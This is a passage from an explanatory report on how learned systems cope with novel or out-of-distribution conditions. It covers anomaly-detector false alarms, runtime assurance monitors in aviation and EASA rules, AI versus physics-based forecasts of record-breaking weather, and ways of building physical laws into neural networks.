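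Some detectors do worse than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 50%. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that MDSEns, a method based on feature distances, had an AUROC of 46.7% on near pictures and 66.5% on far ones, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) added a third class, "extreme" OOD, because some detectors struggle even with very strange inputs.

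*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists 22 earlier detection methods in its comparison. But if the best method depends so much on the test collection, it's hard to see how developers could choose one for an event nobody has described.

### Odd combinations of familiar objects

A scene can be strange even when every object in it is familiar. If a lorry is carrying traffic lights, for example, a driving system may recognise the lights correctly and brake for them, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects will find none.

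In 2023 Amine Elhafsi, Marco Pavone and others, mostly at Stanford University, tried using a large language model for such cases. A vision program listed the objects in the scene, and the language model judged from the list whether anything might confuse the vehicle. Language models can do this because people have written a lot about what traffic lights are for and where they belong. Some of the same researchers later used a fast detector for routine monitoring and ran the slower language model only after the detector raised an alarm.

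The approach depends on the first program's description, so it works better for objects with names, such as a stop sign on a billboard, than for a faint glow or a slow change in engine readings. A language model may also flag many harmless scenes as odd, and when real events are rare, even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem.

### False alarms when real events are rare

Suppose a new kind of event happens on one flight in 100,000. A detector catches 95% of these events (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary flights. In 100,000 flights one would expect:

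- one real event, with a 95% chance of an alarm;
- 99,999 × 0.05, or about 5,000, false alarms.

That makes about 5,000 false alarms for each real event, or 5,263 for each real event the system detects. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would get about 50 false alarms every day and a real event roughly every 100 days, so crews would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

Such a detector would have an FPR95 of 5%, far better than the near results in the table, but it would still raise too many false alarms to be useful as a warning to the crew. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more events. If the scores of ordinary flights and real events follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows one false alarm in 100,000 flights catches only about one real event in six.

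Requiring two detectors to agree helps if their errors are independent. Two detectors like the one above would together catch 90% of the events and give about 250 false alarms per 100,000 flights, or 277 for each true alarm. But turbulence or a dirty camera might well set off both.

The importance of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. With 5,263 false alarms for each true one, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real event is more than 5,263 times the harm it causes in a false alarm. Saving the sensor data for engineers or running a slower check could easily meet that standard, but diverting to another airport rarely would.

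### What can follow an alarm

One response, called runtime assurance, is to hand control to a simpler system that engineers have shown to be safe under stated assumptions. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard. A monitor checks the outputs of a complex function, such as a learned controller. If they cross a preset limit, a switch hands control to a recovery function. Developers can use this arrangement when they cannot prove the complex function safe before it enters service.

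The switch has to happen early enough for the recovery function to work. Suppose an aircraft is drifting towards the edge of a taxiway at 2 metres a second, and the recovery function needs up to 3 seconds to stop the drift. The monitor then has to trigger the switch at least 6 metres from the edge, plus an allowance for its own delay.

A monitor of this kind reacts to a drift towards the edge whether the cause is a worn tyre or something no one has seen before, so it doesn't need to recognise what is unfamiliar. Torens and colleagues mention a taxiing system called TaxiNet, whose monitor used position and motion sensors as well as cameras to check for large deviations from the centreline. Another system monitored its camera-based controller for declining performance and could switch to a different network or a traditional controller.

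Runtime assurance has two weak points. If the monitor relies on a false reading, as MCAS did in the Lion Air crash, it may switch to the recovery function at the wrong time or not at all. The event that makes the switch necessary may also violate the recovery function's assumptions. For instance, engineers might verify a backup autopilot for every normal flying condition without considering a 747 whose engines have all failed.

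A vehicle on the ground can often stop or wait for a person to help. A robotaxi, for example, can send a remote worker a request to confirm what its sensors detect. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but it might break off a landing, turn back, or use a system such as Garmin Autoland, which can land a light aircraft without the pilot.

The research on solo cruise found that handing over to a pilot takes time, especially if the pilot has been asleep. EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training and effective ways to receive alerts, override the system and recover.

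### A monitor on a test drone

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a monitor for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A learned program used a camera to detect people on the landing pad, and the drone had to abandon the landing if the program found any. The flight tests used puppets in place of people.

The researchers set one range of conditions for the aircraft and a narrower operational design domain (ODD) for the learned program, based on the training data and engineering judgement.

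| Condition | Aircraft | Learned program (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The last 20 metres of a landing are outside the program's ODD, so a safe landing cannot depend on the program alone.

A second set of checks measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges. The monitor compared these with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training pictures. Torens and colleagues concluded that ODD monitoring can support both performance and safety. The four measures catch dark or badly blurred pictures well, but a picture of a person in an unusual costume could have ordinary values on all of them.

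### EASA's guidance on the ODD and monitoring

EASA's March 2024 concept paper uses the operational design domain (ODD) both to choose the training data and to monitor the data a system receives in service. The ODD covers each condition's range, distribution and links with other conditions; for example, the highest permitted speed may depend on altitude. According to Torens and colleagues, the paper's objectives require supervising both the ODD and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A poster by Torens and Gupta (2025) likewise describes supervising environmental conditions during operation as mandatory.

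Applicants also have to show that their data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as proof that the ODD contains no critical gaps. Such proof gets difficult as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions, each divided into ten ranges, give 10 billion combinations, and testing one every second would take more than 300 years.

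EASA's stated aim is confidence that models are robust in all "foreseeable" conditions. Even complete coverage would leave out conditions that nobody foresaw. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also criticises the guidance for containing little on how developers should turn assumptions about a whole system into an ODD for its learned part.

EASA partly compensates by restricting what learned systems may do. It will at first exclude them from the two most demanding assurance levels, which aviation normally reserves for parts whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The guidance also covers only models that do not change after approval. As Hayes and Skogstad explain, developers can use data from a flight to improve a model, but the new version needs certification before it flies. A system that encountered a new hazard therefore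 could not learn from it during the same flight.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

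EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. In September, EASA suggested that other authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour and changes in the data after a system enters service.

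## Record-breaking weather: learned forecasts compared with physics-based ones

A weather model has to forecast even the unfamiliar situations that a detector can at most flag, and anyone can check its forecast a few days later. Weather services now run learned models alongside physics-based ones, so both kinds forecast the same heatwaves and storms. Some of these events break local records, meaning they are more extreme than any previously recorded for that place and season. Researchers can therefore compare the two approaches on thousands of such events.

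### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A computer uses the equations for moving air, heat and water to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this step until it reaches the day of interest. The model approximates anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. Many consider the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) the best of this kind. Its most detailed single forecast, HRES, uses boxes about 9 km wide.

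A learned model such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses a similar grid but contains no equations of motion. Its developers trained a network on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own prediction as the next input. A forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

Learned models still depend on physics-based ones, which help produce both the training data and the starting conditions for most new forecasts, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). The comparison is therefore mainly about how each model gets from today's weather to next week's.

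Small errors in the starting conditions grow with time, so nearly identical conditions in the morning can lead to different weather by the afternoon. An ensemble forecast gives several dozen possible outcomes instead of the single one a deterministic forecast gives. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 members exceed 40°C, one can read that as a 20% chance of temperatures above 40°C.

Suppose a learned model receives the same atmospheric data on ten mornings, and the temperature then reaches 38°C on eight of the days and 43°C on the other two. Developers usually train deterministic models to minimize squared error, and the single forecast that does so here is the mean, 39°C, which is not the temperature on any of the days. HRES, a physics-based model, instead computes one possible course of the weather, so its forecast would be nearer 38°C or 43°C.

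### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test whether a learned model can forecast events stronger than any in its training data by removing the strong examples and training it again. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early deterministic model. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no case of it.

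The researchers trained separate versions on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least about 178 km/h). Others lacked such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The test storms, from 2018 to 2023, were all Category 5, with winds of at least 252 km/h.

All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones from any region could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. A global average can hide such a failure. If cyclones covered 0.5% of the map and the squared error there rose to ten times the error elsewhere, the average would rise by only 4.5%.

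The versions that lacked strong storms in just one ocean did better. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model showed promise in using strong storms in one region to forecast them in another. Since the versions differed mainly in their training data, comparing them gives unusually direct evidence that the missing storms mattered. Newer models might perform better, but they would also need to be tested with strong storms left out of their training data, because forecasting strong storms is easier after training on others.

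### Extrapolation and translocation in Dubai

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai airport, about as much as it usually gets in a year and a half. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier write in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the country's wettest station measured 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts of this storm by three learned models: GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi. The rainfall was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that GraphCast and AIFS still forecast it up to eight days ahead.

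The explanation may be that the models learned from storms elsewhere, since their training data cover the whole globe. This storm was new to Dubai, but other regions have had similar ones with as much rain. Sun and colleagues use the term "translocation" for applying a pattern learned in one region to another. True extrapolation would require a forecast beyond the training examples from every region.

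The cyclone experiment tested both translocation and extrapolation. When strong storms were missing from the training data for only one ocean, FourCastNet could draw on those from other oceans, but when they were missing everywhere, it had to extrapolate and failed. Dubai is a single event, so it shows that translocation can work but not how often. Anyone who claims that a model forecast an unprecedented event should also specify where it was unprecedented.

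### Heat, cold and wind records around the world

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) went beyond case studies and examined every record set over land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, all deterministic models.

The researchers defined a record separately for each grid box and calendar month. A July temperature counted as a heat record if it was higher than every July value for the same box in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They checked 244,450 boxes twice a day for 2020 and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record. These records came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring boxes for several days.

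Across all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018 and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather for daily use.

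The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. With a hard cap at 40°C, for example, a forecast would be 1 degree too low on a 41°C day and 4 degrees too low on a 44°C day. The physics-based model, HRES, had nearly constant errors for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

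Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations are not limited by past records. This agrees with the theory that neural networks often extrapolate badly. But weather that breaks a local record may lie well within the range of the global training data, as in Dubai, so the theory alone does not predict that learned forecasts will be capped at each local record.

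The learned models also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. If so, agreement among them would be weak evidence that their forecast of an extreme event is right.

### Scoring only the days when a record fell

The finding that learned models underestimate records depends partly on which days one scores. Suppose the old record in the example of the ten similar mornings is 40°C, so the two 43°C days break it. The table compares three models by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.

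| Model | Forecast | Error on the 2 record days | Error on all 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39°C every day | 4.0°C | 2.0°C |
| B | 43°C every day | 0°C | 4.5°C |
| C | 43°C on two days picked at random, 38°C on the rest | 4.5°C on average | 2.8°C on average |

Model B is perfect on the record days but raises eight false alarms on the others. It ranks first when scored only on the record days but last when scored on all ten. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

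It also affects the apparent cap. Model A's forecast would be 4 degrees too low on a 43°C day and 6 degrees too low on a 45°C day, because it forecasts the average of what might happen. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that growing underestimation does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate, since even an ideal forecast of the average would show it.

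But Model C shows a limit to this objection. Like HRES, it forecasts one possible outcome, and it forecasts 43°C exactly as often as 43°C occurs. It still does worse than A on the record days because it usually forecasts 43°C on the wrong days. The difference between an average and a possible outcome therefore does not fully explain why HRES did better on records. HRES may also have forecast extremes too often, contained more information about when they would occur, or benefited from the choice of data used to check it. If none of these is true, the learned models really did have trouble with weather outside their training data.

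Zhang and colleagues were aware of the dilemma, so they also drew curves that account for false alarms and scored cases in which the forecasts, not the observations, exceeded the record. HRES still performed better in these tests.

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, including the lead author of the earlier paper, revisited the problem in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora, on records from 2022, and checked all four against the same ECMWF data. The figures below restate their percentages as counts per 100 heat records that occurred, with all lead times combined.

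| Model | Correctly forecast | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most heat records, but about two thirds of the records it forecast did not occur. It was generally the most accurate for heat, cold and wind when the researchers scored only cases in which a record was broken. When they used a squared error that also counts false forecasts of records, Aurora generally came first, and HRES did worse than all the learned models at longer lead times.

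The second score is also biased. It can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and it favours models trained to forecast an average. Biegert and colleagues adjusted for systematic errors and found that the models contained broadly similar information about records, although Pangu-Weather contained less.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches about 26 more than Aurora and raises 88 more false alarms. For someone who expects a record only when the model forecasts one, HRES is the better choice if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A weather service could also issue warnings when Aurora's forecast comes close to the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms.

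### Ensembles on record heat

An ensemble avoids some of these difficulties because it gives a probability. The Brier score measures the quality of such forecasts as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the ten-day example, a forecast of 20% every day scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of 0% scores 0.20, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.80, so exaggerating the risk worsens the score.

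Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used this score to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They tested forecasts of near-surface temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, because weather services usually correct a model's output before publishing it.

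| Ensemble | Better Brier score than ECMWF's on heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every member | Error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

The ranges cover different lead times, and the last three rows share one range for the error. Many records fell outside the range of ECMWF's ensemble, largely because its members were too similar and often too cool. The correction, which relied on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, fixed much of this, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

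On 19 July 2022, London broke its temperature record. Both 36 and 12 hours beforehand, every member of the ECMWF ensemble forecast a lower temperature than ECMWF's data later showed. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near that value.

The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the starting conditions of HRES, which are ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the time. These showed 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 showed 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When they checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score than the learned ensembles for records three days ahead, although the learned ensembles did better at some other times of day.

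In a more independent check against 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still higher than every member of each learned ensemble, compared with just over 60% for ECMWF's ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021. This is a weakness because some of the 2022 records may have been lower than values in the model's training data.

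### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by counting records against all the years from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, on forecasts for 2022 from two to ten days ahead. They also asked what happens as events move further beyond the old record, which they measured as

depth = (new value − old record) / s

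where s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values over the years. If the old record is 40°C and s is 1.5°C, a 43°C day has a depth of 2. For cold records they reversed the sign and used the lowest values.

Their main score combines the chance of passing a threshold with how far past it the temperature or wind goes. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18–34% at the old heat record and by 55–62% at a depth of 2. The result at a depth of 2 seems to contradict the idea of a cap, but only 28 readings in the year reached that depth, and some may come from the same heatwave.

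Most of the improvement on heat of that depth came from fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 readings themselves, three of the four learned ensembles scored worse than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but a model whose forecasts were capped near the old record would avoid them too, so these results are not good evidence of extrapolation. Some of ECMWF's false alarms may also reflect a difference between its typical climate and that of ERA5, which was used to set the thresholds.

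The results for cold are stronger evidence. Two days ahead, all four learned ensembles did better than ECMWF's on the 203 readings at a depth of 2 or more. WeatherNext 2's average score was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for ECMWF (lower is better). For wind, ArchesWeatherGen did better than ECMWF at every depth and lead time, while GenCast-mini did worse throughout. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost their advantage on the deepest records at longer lead times.

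Van Velthoven and colleagues also rechecked the deterministic forecasts for 2020. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, but larger errors when they were compared with HRES's own starting conditions. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both comparisons. The best-supported part of the earlier result is therefore that learned models underestimate record winds, although scoring only observed records still favours HRES.

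### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

Learned ensembles also fall short on wind in tropical cyclones, though they often forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025, scoring how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's actual position. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and a version of GenCast for daily use did better on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, an earlier GenCast beat ECMWF on 68% and FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

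Both FGN and GenCast underestimated cyclones' peak winds at short and medium lead times in 2025, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. A cyclone's path depends largely on the broad winds around it, which need not be unusual, so a good track forecast does not require much extrapolation. Its peak winds depend more on small structures near its centre. ERA5 underestimates these winds, so the learned models may be reproducing a fault in their training data. The developers had trained both models further on more detailed ECMWF data, but this did not remove the weakness.

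FGN did learn how wind and pressure vary together, although its training scored each one separately. Stronger cyclones usually have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data (−1 would mean that ranking cyclones from strongest to weakest wind also ranked them from lowest to highest pressure). Forecasts that match this relation can still make the winds too weak and the central pressure too high.

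In their track comparison, Chalumeau and colleagues started each forecast 12 hours before the first wind report of a known storm, so they did not test whether the models forecast cyclones that never formed. The position score also used only the ensemble members in which a tracking program found the right storm. These were 79% of FGN's members and 66% of ECMWF's, so leaving out the others probably didn't create FGN's advantage. The models had learned from past cyclones of all strengths, so this comparison tests them on rare events, unlike the experiment that removed some cyclones from the training data.

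### How new is a record?

A record-breaking day is a fairly mild kind of novelty. The temperature may be higher than ever before, but it is a familiar quantity produced by the same physical laws, and the conditions that lead to it appear in the model's inputs before the event. On Flight 009, by contrast, the possibilities the crew considered did not include the actual cause.

A physics-based weather model does not automatically account for causes missing from its equations. If ash or smoke blocks the sun, the model will overestimate the next day's temperature unless its developers have included the effect or new observations correct the forecast. HRES can calculate a hotter day than any on record because its developers already knew which quantities matter.

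For the same reason, researchers can simulate extreme weather that nobody has recorded. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions for a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the new forecast, the storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Developers could add such storms to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest. But someone has to choose what to simulate, and the simulated storms can only be as realistic as the model allows.

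Weather forecasters also get far more feedback than the designers of emergency systems do, because they can check forecasts every day and correct typical errors. Success in forecasting record heat is therefore encouraging for systems that face stronger versions of known conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about how systems would handle new causes of failure.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps some physical equations and learns the rest. NeuralGCM, developed by Google researchers and others, calculates large-scale air movement from equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. The equations might help it forecast extremes, but there is little evidence so far.

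NeuralGCM does not forecast temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues tested it on 2020 temperatures roughly 1.5 km above sea level. It beat ECMWF's ensemble at most thresholds for extreme heat, but for records the difference was not statistically significant. In the first part of the forecast its ensemble members were too similar to one another, and its overall scores were worse than ECMWF's. Temperature at that height is also easier to forecast than near the ground, so these results do not show whether NeuralGCM would do better than WeatherNext 2 on near-ground records.

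Another approach couples two complete models. WRF, a physics-based regional model, calculates local weather in detail but needs a global forecast for the air entering the region. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers took that forecast from Pangu-Weather instead of the American physics-based global model. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

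This division of work suits each model's strengths, since the learned model forecasts the broad flow of air, for which it has many examples, and the physical equations calculate the extreme local rain. However, one flood does not show how often the combination would do better or how many false alarms it would raise.

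## Building physical laws into learned models

Developers of hybrid weather models choose which processes to compute with equations and which with a neural network. There are several ways to combine the two, and a pendulum is simple enough to show what each one guarantees outside the training data.

### Four ways to model a pendulum

A weight on a light rod of length L, swinging without friction, obeys

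θ″ = −(g/L) × sin θ

Here θ is its angle from the vertical in radians, θ″ is the angle's acceleration, and g is the strength of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose L is one metre and the developers have recorded only swings of up to 20°, but want to predict its motion after a release from 120°.

If a ReLU network learned the pull of gravity from these recordings, its predictions would continue in a straight line beyond 20°. The predicted pull would be about 15% too strong at 60°. At 120° it would be about 2.3 times the real pull, which weakens above 90°.

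A **physics-informed network** has a penalty for violating the equation. The network predicts the angle θ̂ for any time and any starting angle, and the computer minimises

average of (θ̂ − measured angle)² + w × average of (θ̂″ + (g/L) × sin θ̂)²

The first average covers the measurements. The second covers check points that the developers choose, and w sets its weight. The computer finds θ̂″ by differentiating the network's formula, so the check points need no measurements. Developers can place some on swings from 120°, which no one has recorded.

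The penalty strongly encourages the model to obey the equation but doesn't guarantee that it will. Training may leave some violations, and the penalty does little to constrain predictions for a release from 150° if the check points stop at 120°. The equation alone also doesn't determine a single motion, since a motionless pendulum satisfies it too. The penalty also depends on accurate numbers. If the developers enter a length 10% too great, the predicted swings take 5% too long, and after ten swings the model places the pendulum on the wrong side.

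A **Hamiltonian network** conserves energy by its structure. Physicists call the total energy, written as a function of position q and momentum p, the Hamiltonian, H. The network learns H, and the program computes the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate at which H changes along the motion is then

∂H/∂q × ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p × ∂H/∂q = 0

This is true for any function H, so the model conserves the quantity it has learned, at 20° or at 120°, apart from small numerical errors. But that quantity may not be the real energy. The pendulum's potential energy is proportional to 1 − cos θ. The formula θ²/2 matches this to within about 1% up to 20°, but is 46% too high at 120°. A network that had learned θ²/2 would predict that a full swing from 120° takes 2.0 seconds, when it actually takes 2.75 seconds.

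Building in conservation of energy can also be a mistake, because some systems lose energy. A pendulum that loses 3% of its amplitude with each swing has about 5% left after 100 swings, while the Hamiltonian network predicts no loss. Developers can add a friction term if they know they need one.

Other developers build in a **symmetry**. The pull at −θ is the exact opposite of the pull at θ, so they can take any network n and use

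f(θ) = ½ × (n(θ) − n(−θ))

A pendulum model with built-in mirror symmetry also learns the left half of the swing from recordings of the right half. If the network receives sin θ and cos θ instead of the angle θ, its output is also the same after a full turn. Both properties hold at every angle, but neither determines how strong the pull is at 120°. A magnet on one side of a real pendulum would break the mirror symmetry, and this network could not fit the motion even if trained on recordings of it.

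Finally, developers can keep the known equation and add a **learned correction**, r:

θ″ = −(g/L) × sin θ + r(θ, θ′)

where θ′ is the speed of the swing. The network only has to learn what the equation leaves out, such as air resistance. NeuralGCM, the hybrid weather model, divides the work in a similar way.

Suppose the resistance grows with the square of the speed. A pendulum released from 120° reaches about five times the highest speed in the recordings, and a correction that continues in a straight line would give only about a third of the true resistance at that speed. But if the true resistance is 3% of gravity's greatest pull, the error is only 2% of that pull. The known part of the model is still right, so a poor correction does little harm as long as the effect it corrects for stays small.

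If a string replaces the rod and a peg is fixed 75 cm below the pivot, the string catches on the peg on one side of each swing, and only the lowest 25 cm keeps swinging. That half of the swing takes half as long, so a small swing takes about 1.5 seconds instead of 2. All four models would get the timing wrong because none of them includes the peg. But energy is still conserved, so a weight released 6 cm above its lowest point rises very nearly 6 cm on the other side, and predicting that height doesn't require knowing about the peg.

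### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Building in physical laws would matter less if networks learned them on their own. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would do so from planetary orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of positions in different solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen.

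They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force of gravity on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions.

The true force is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample of systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For other samples it returned different formulas, all wrong. The search found the correct law every time when Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that started from the true positions, speeds and masses, so the search didn't cause these errors.

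A network can predict orbits without learning the law of gravity because planets follow ellipses, and it can continue an ellipse without representing what causes it. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When the networks had to reconstruct the whole board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the right one.

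In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first experiment represented positions. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions so that the network would learn to recover from its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

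The table shows how well they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal numbers (1 is perfect).

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

We can see why from the usual way to compute an orbit in short steps of time Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force/mass) × Δt²

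With only two positions, a network has to supply the last term itself. With 100, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

This only partly overturns the idea that a transformer can't learn Newtonian forces from orbits. Every orbit in the new experiment had the same central mass, so the force depended on position alone, while Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test on new tasks. They suspect that a network that represents forces internally would cope better with situations outside its training data, but they did not test that either. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, so developers who chose a model by its accuracy on familiar orbits would have picked one that had not learned Newton's law.

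### Video models outside their trained range

Many researchers hope that a network trained to continue videos will become a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reported discouraging results from an early test of this idea in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained networks from scratch on up to 3 million simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell.

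For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest network's error in speed was 0.012 within the range of sizes and speeds it was trained on. The measuring method accounted for about 0.010 of this. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and larger networks and more videos didn't reliably reduce it. The networks seemed to copy the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network might make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason.

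More training data helped with new combinations of familiar objects, but not with values outside the training range. In another simulation, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object. When Kang and colleagues raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, with ten times as many videos, the share of physically implausible results on unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, got a more favourable result with a real pendulum problem, a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. They took six video models that other developers had trained and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos, with no penalty for breaking physical laws. Before this, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

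A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer to swing from 60° than from 10°. The training videos showed very little of this effect, because only 1% of their two-second windows included swings beyond 45°. Five of the six models still reproduced it when Li and colleagues first showed them two seconds of motion. The researchers also tested the models on lamps about 15% shorter or longer than any in training. Three models always gave these lamps swing times that matched a length beyond the correct end of the trained range, which copying the nearest training example would not produce.

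Two models that Li and colleagues trained from scratch had about half the error of the best of the adapted models on familiar kinds of scene, but they extrapolated the length in fewer than half of the tests. Broad earlier training therefore seems to matter a good deal. That training probably included many swinging objects, so its benefit may be translocation, as with the rain in Dubai, rather than true extrapolation.

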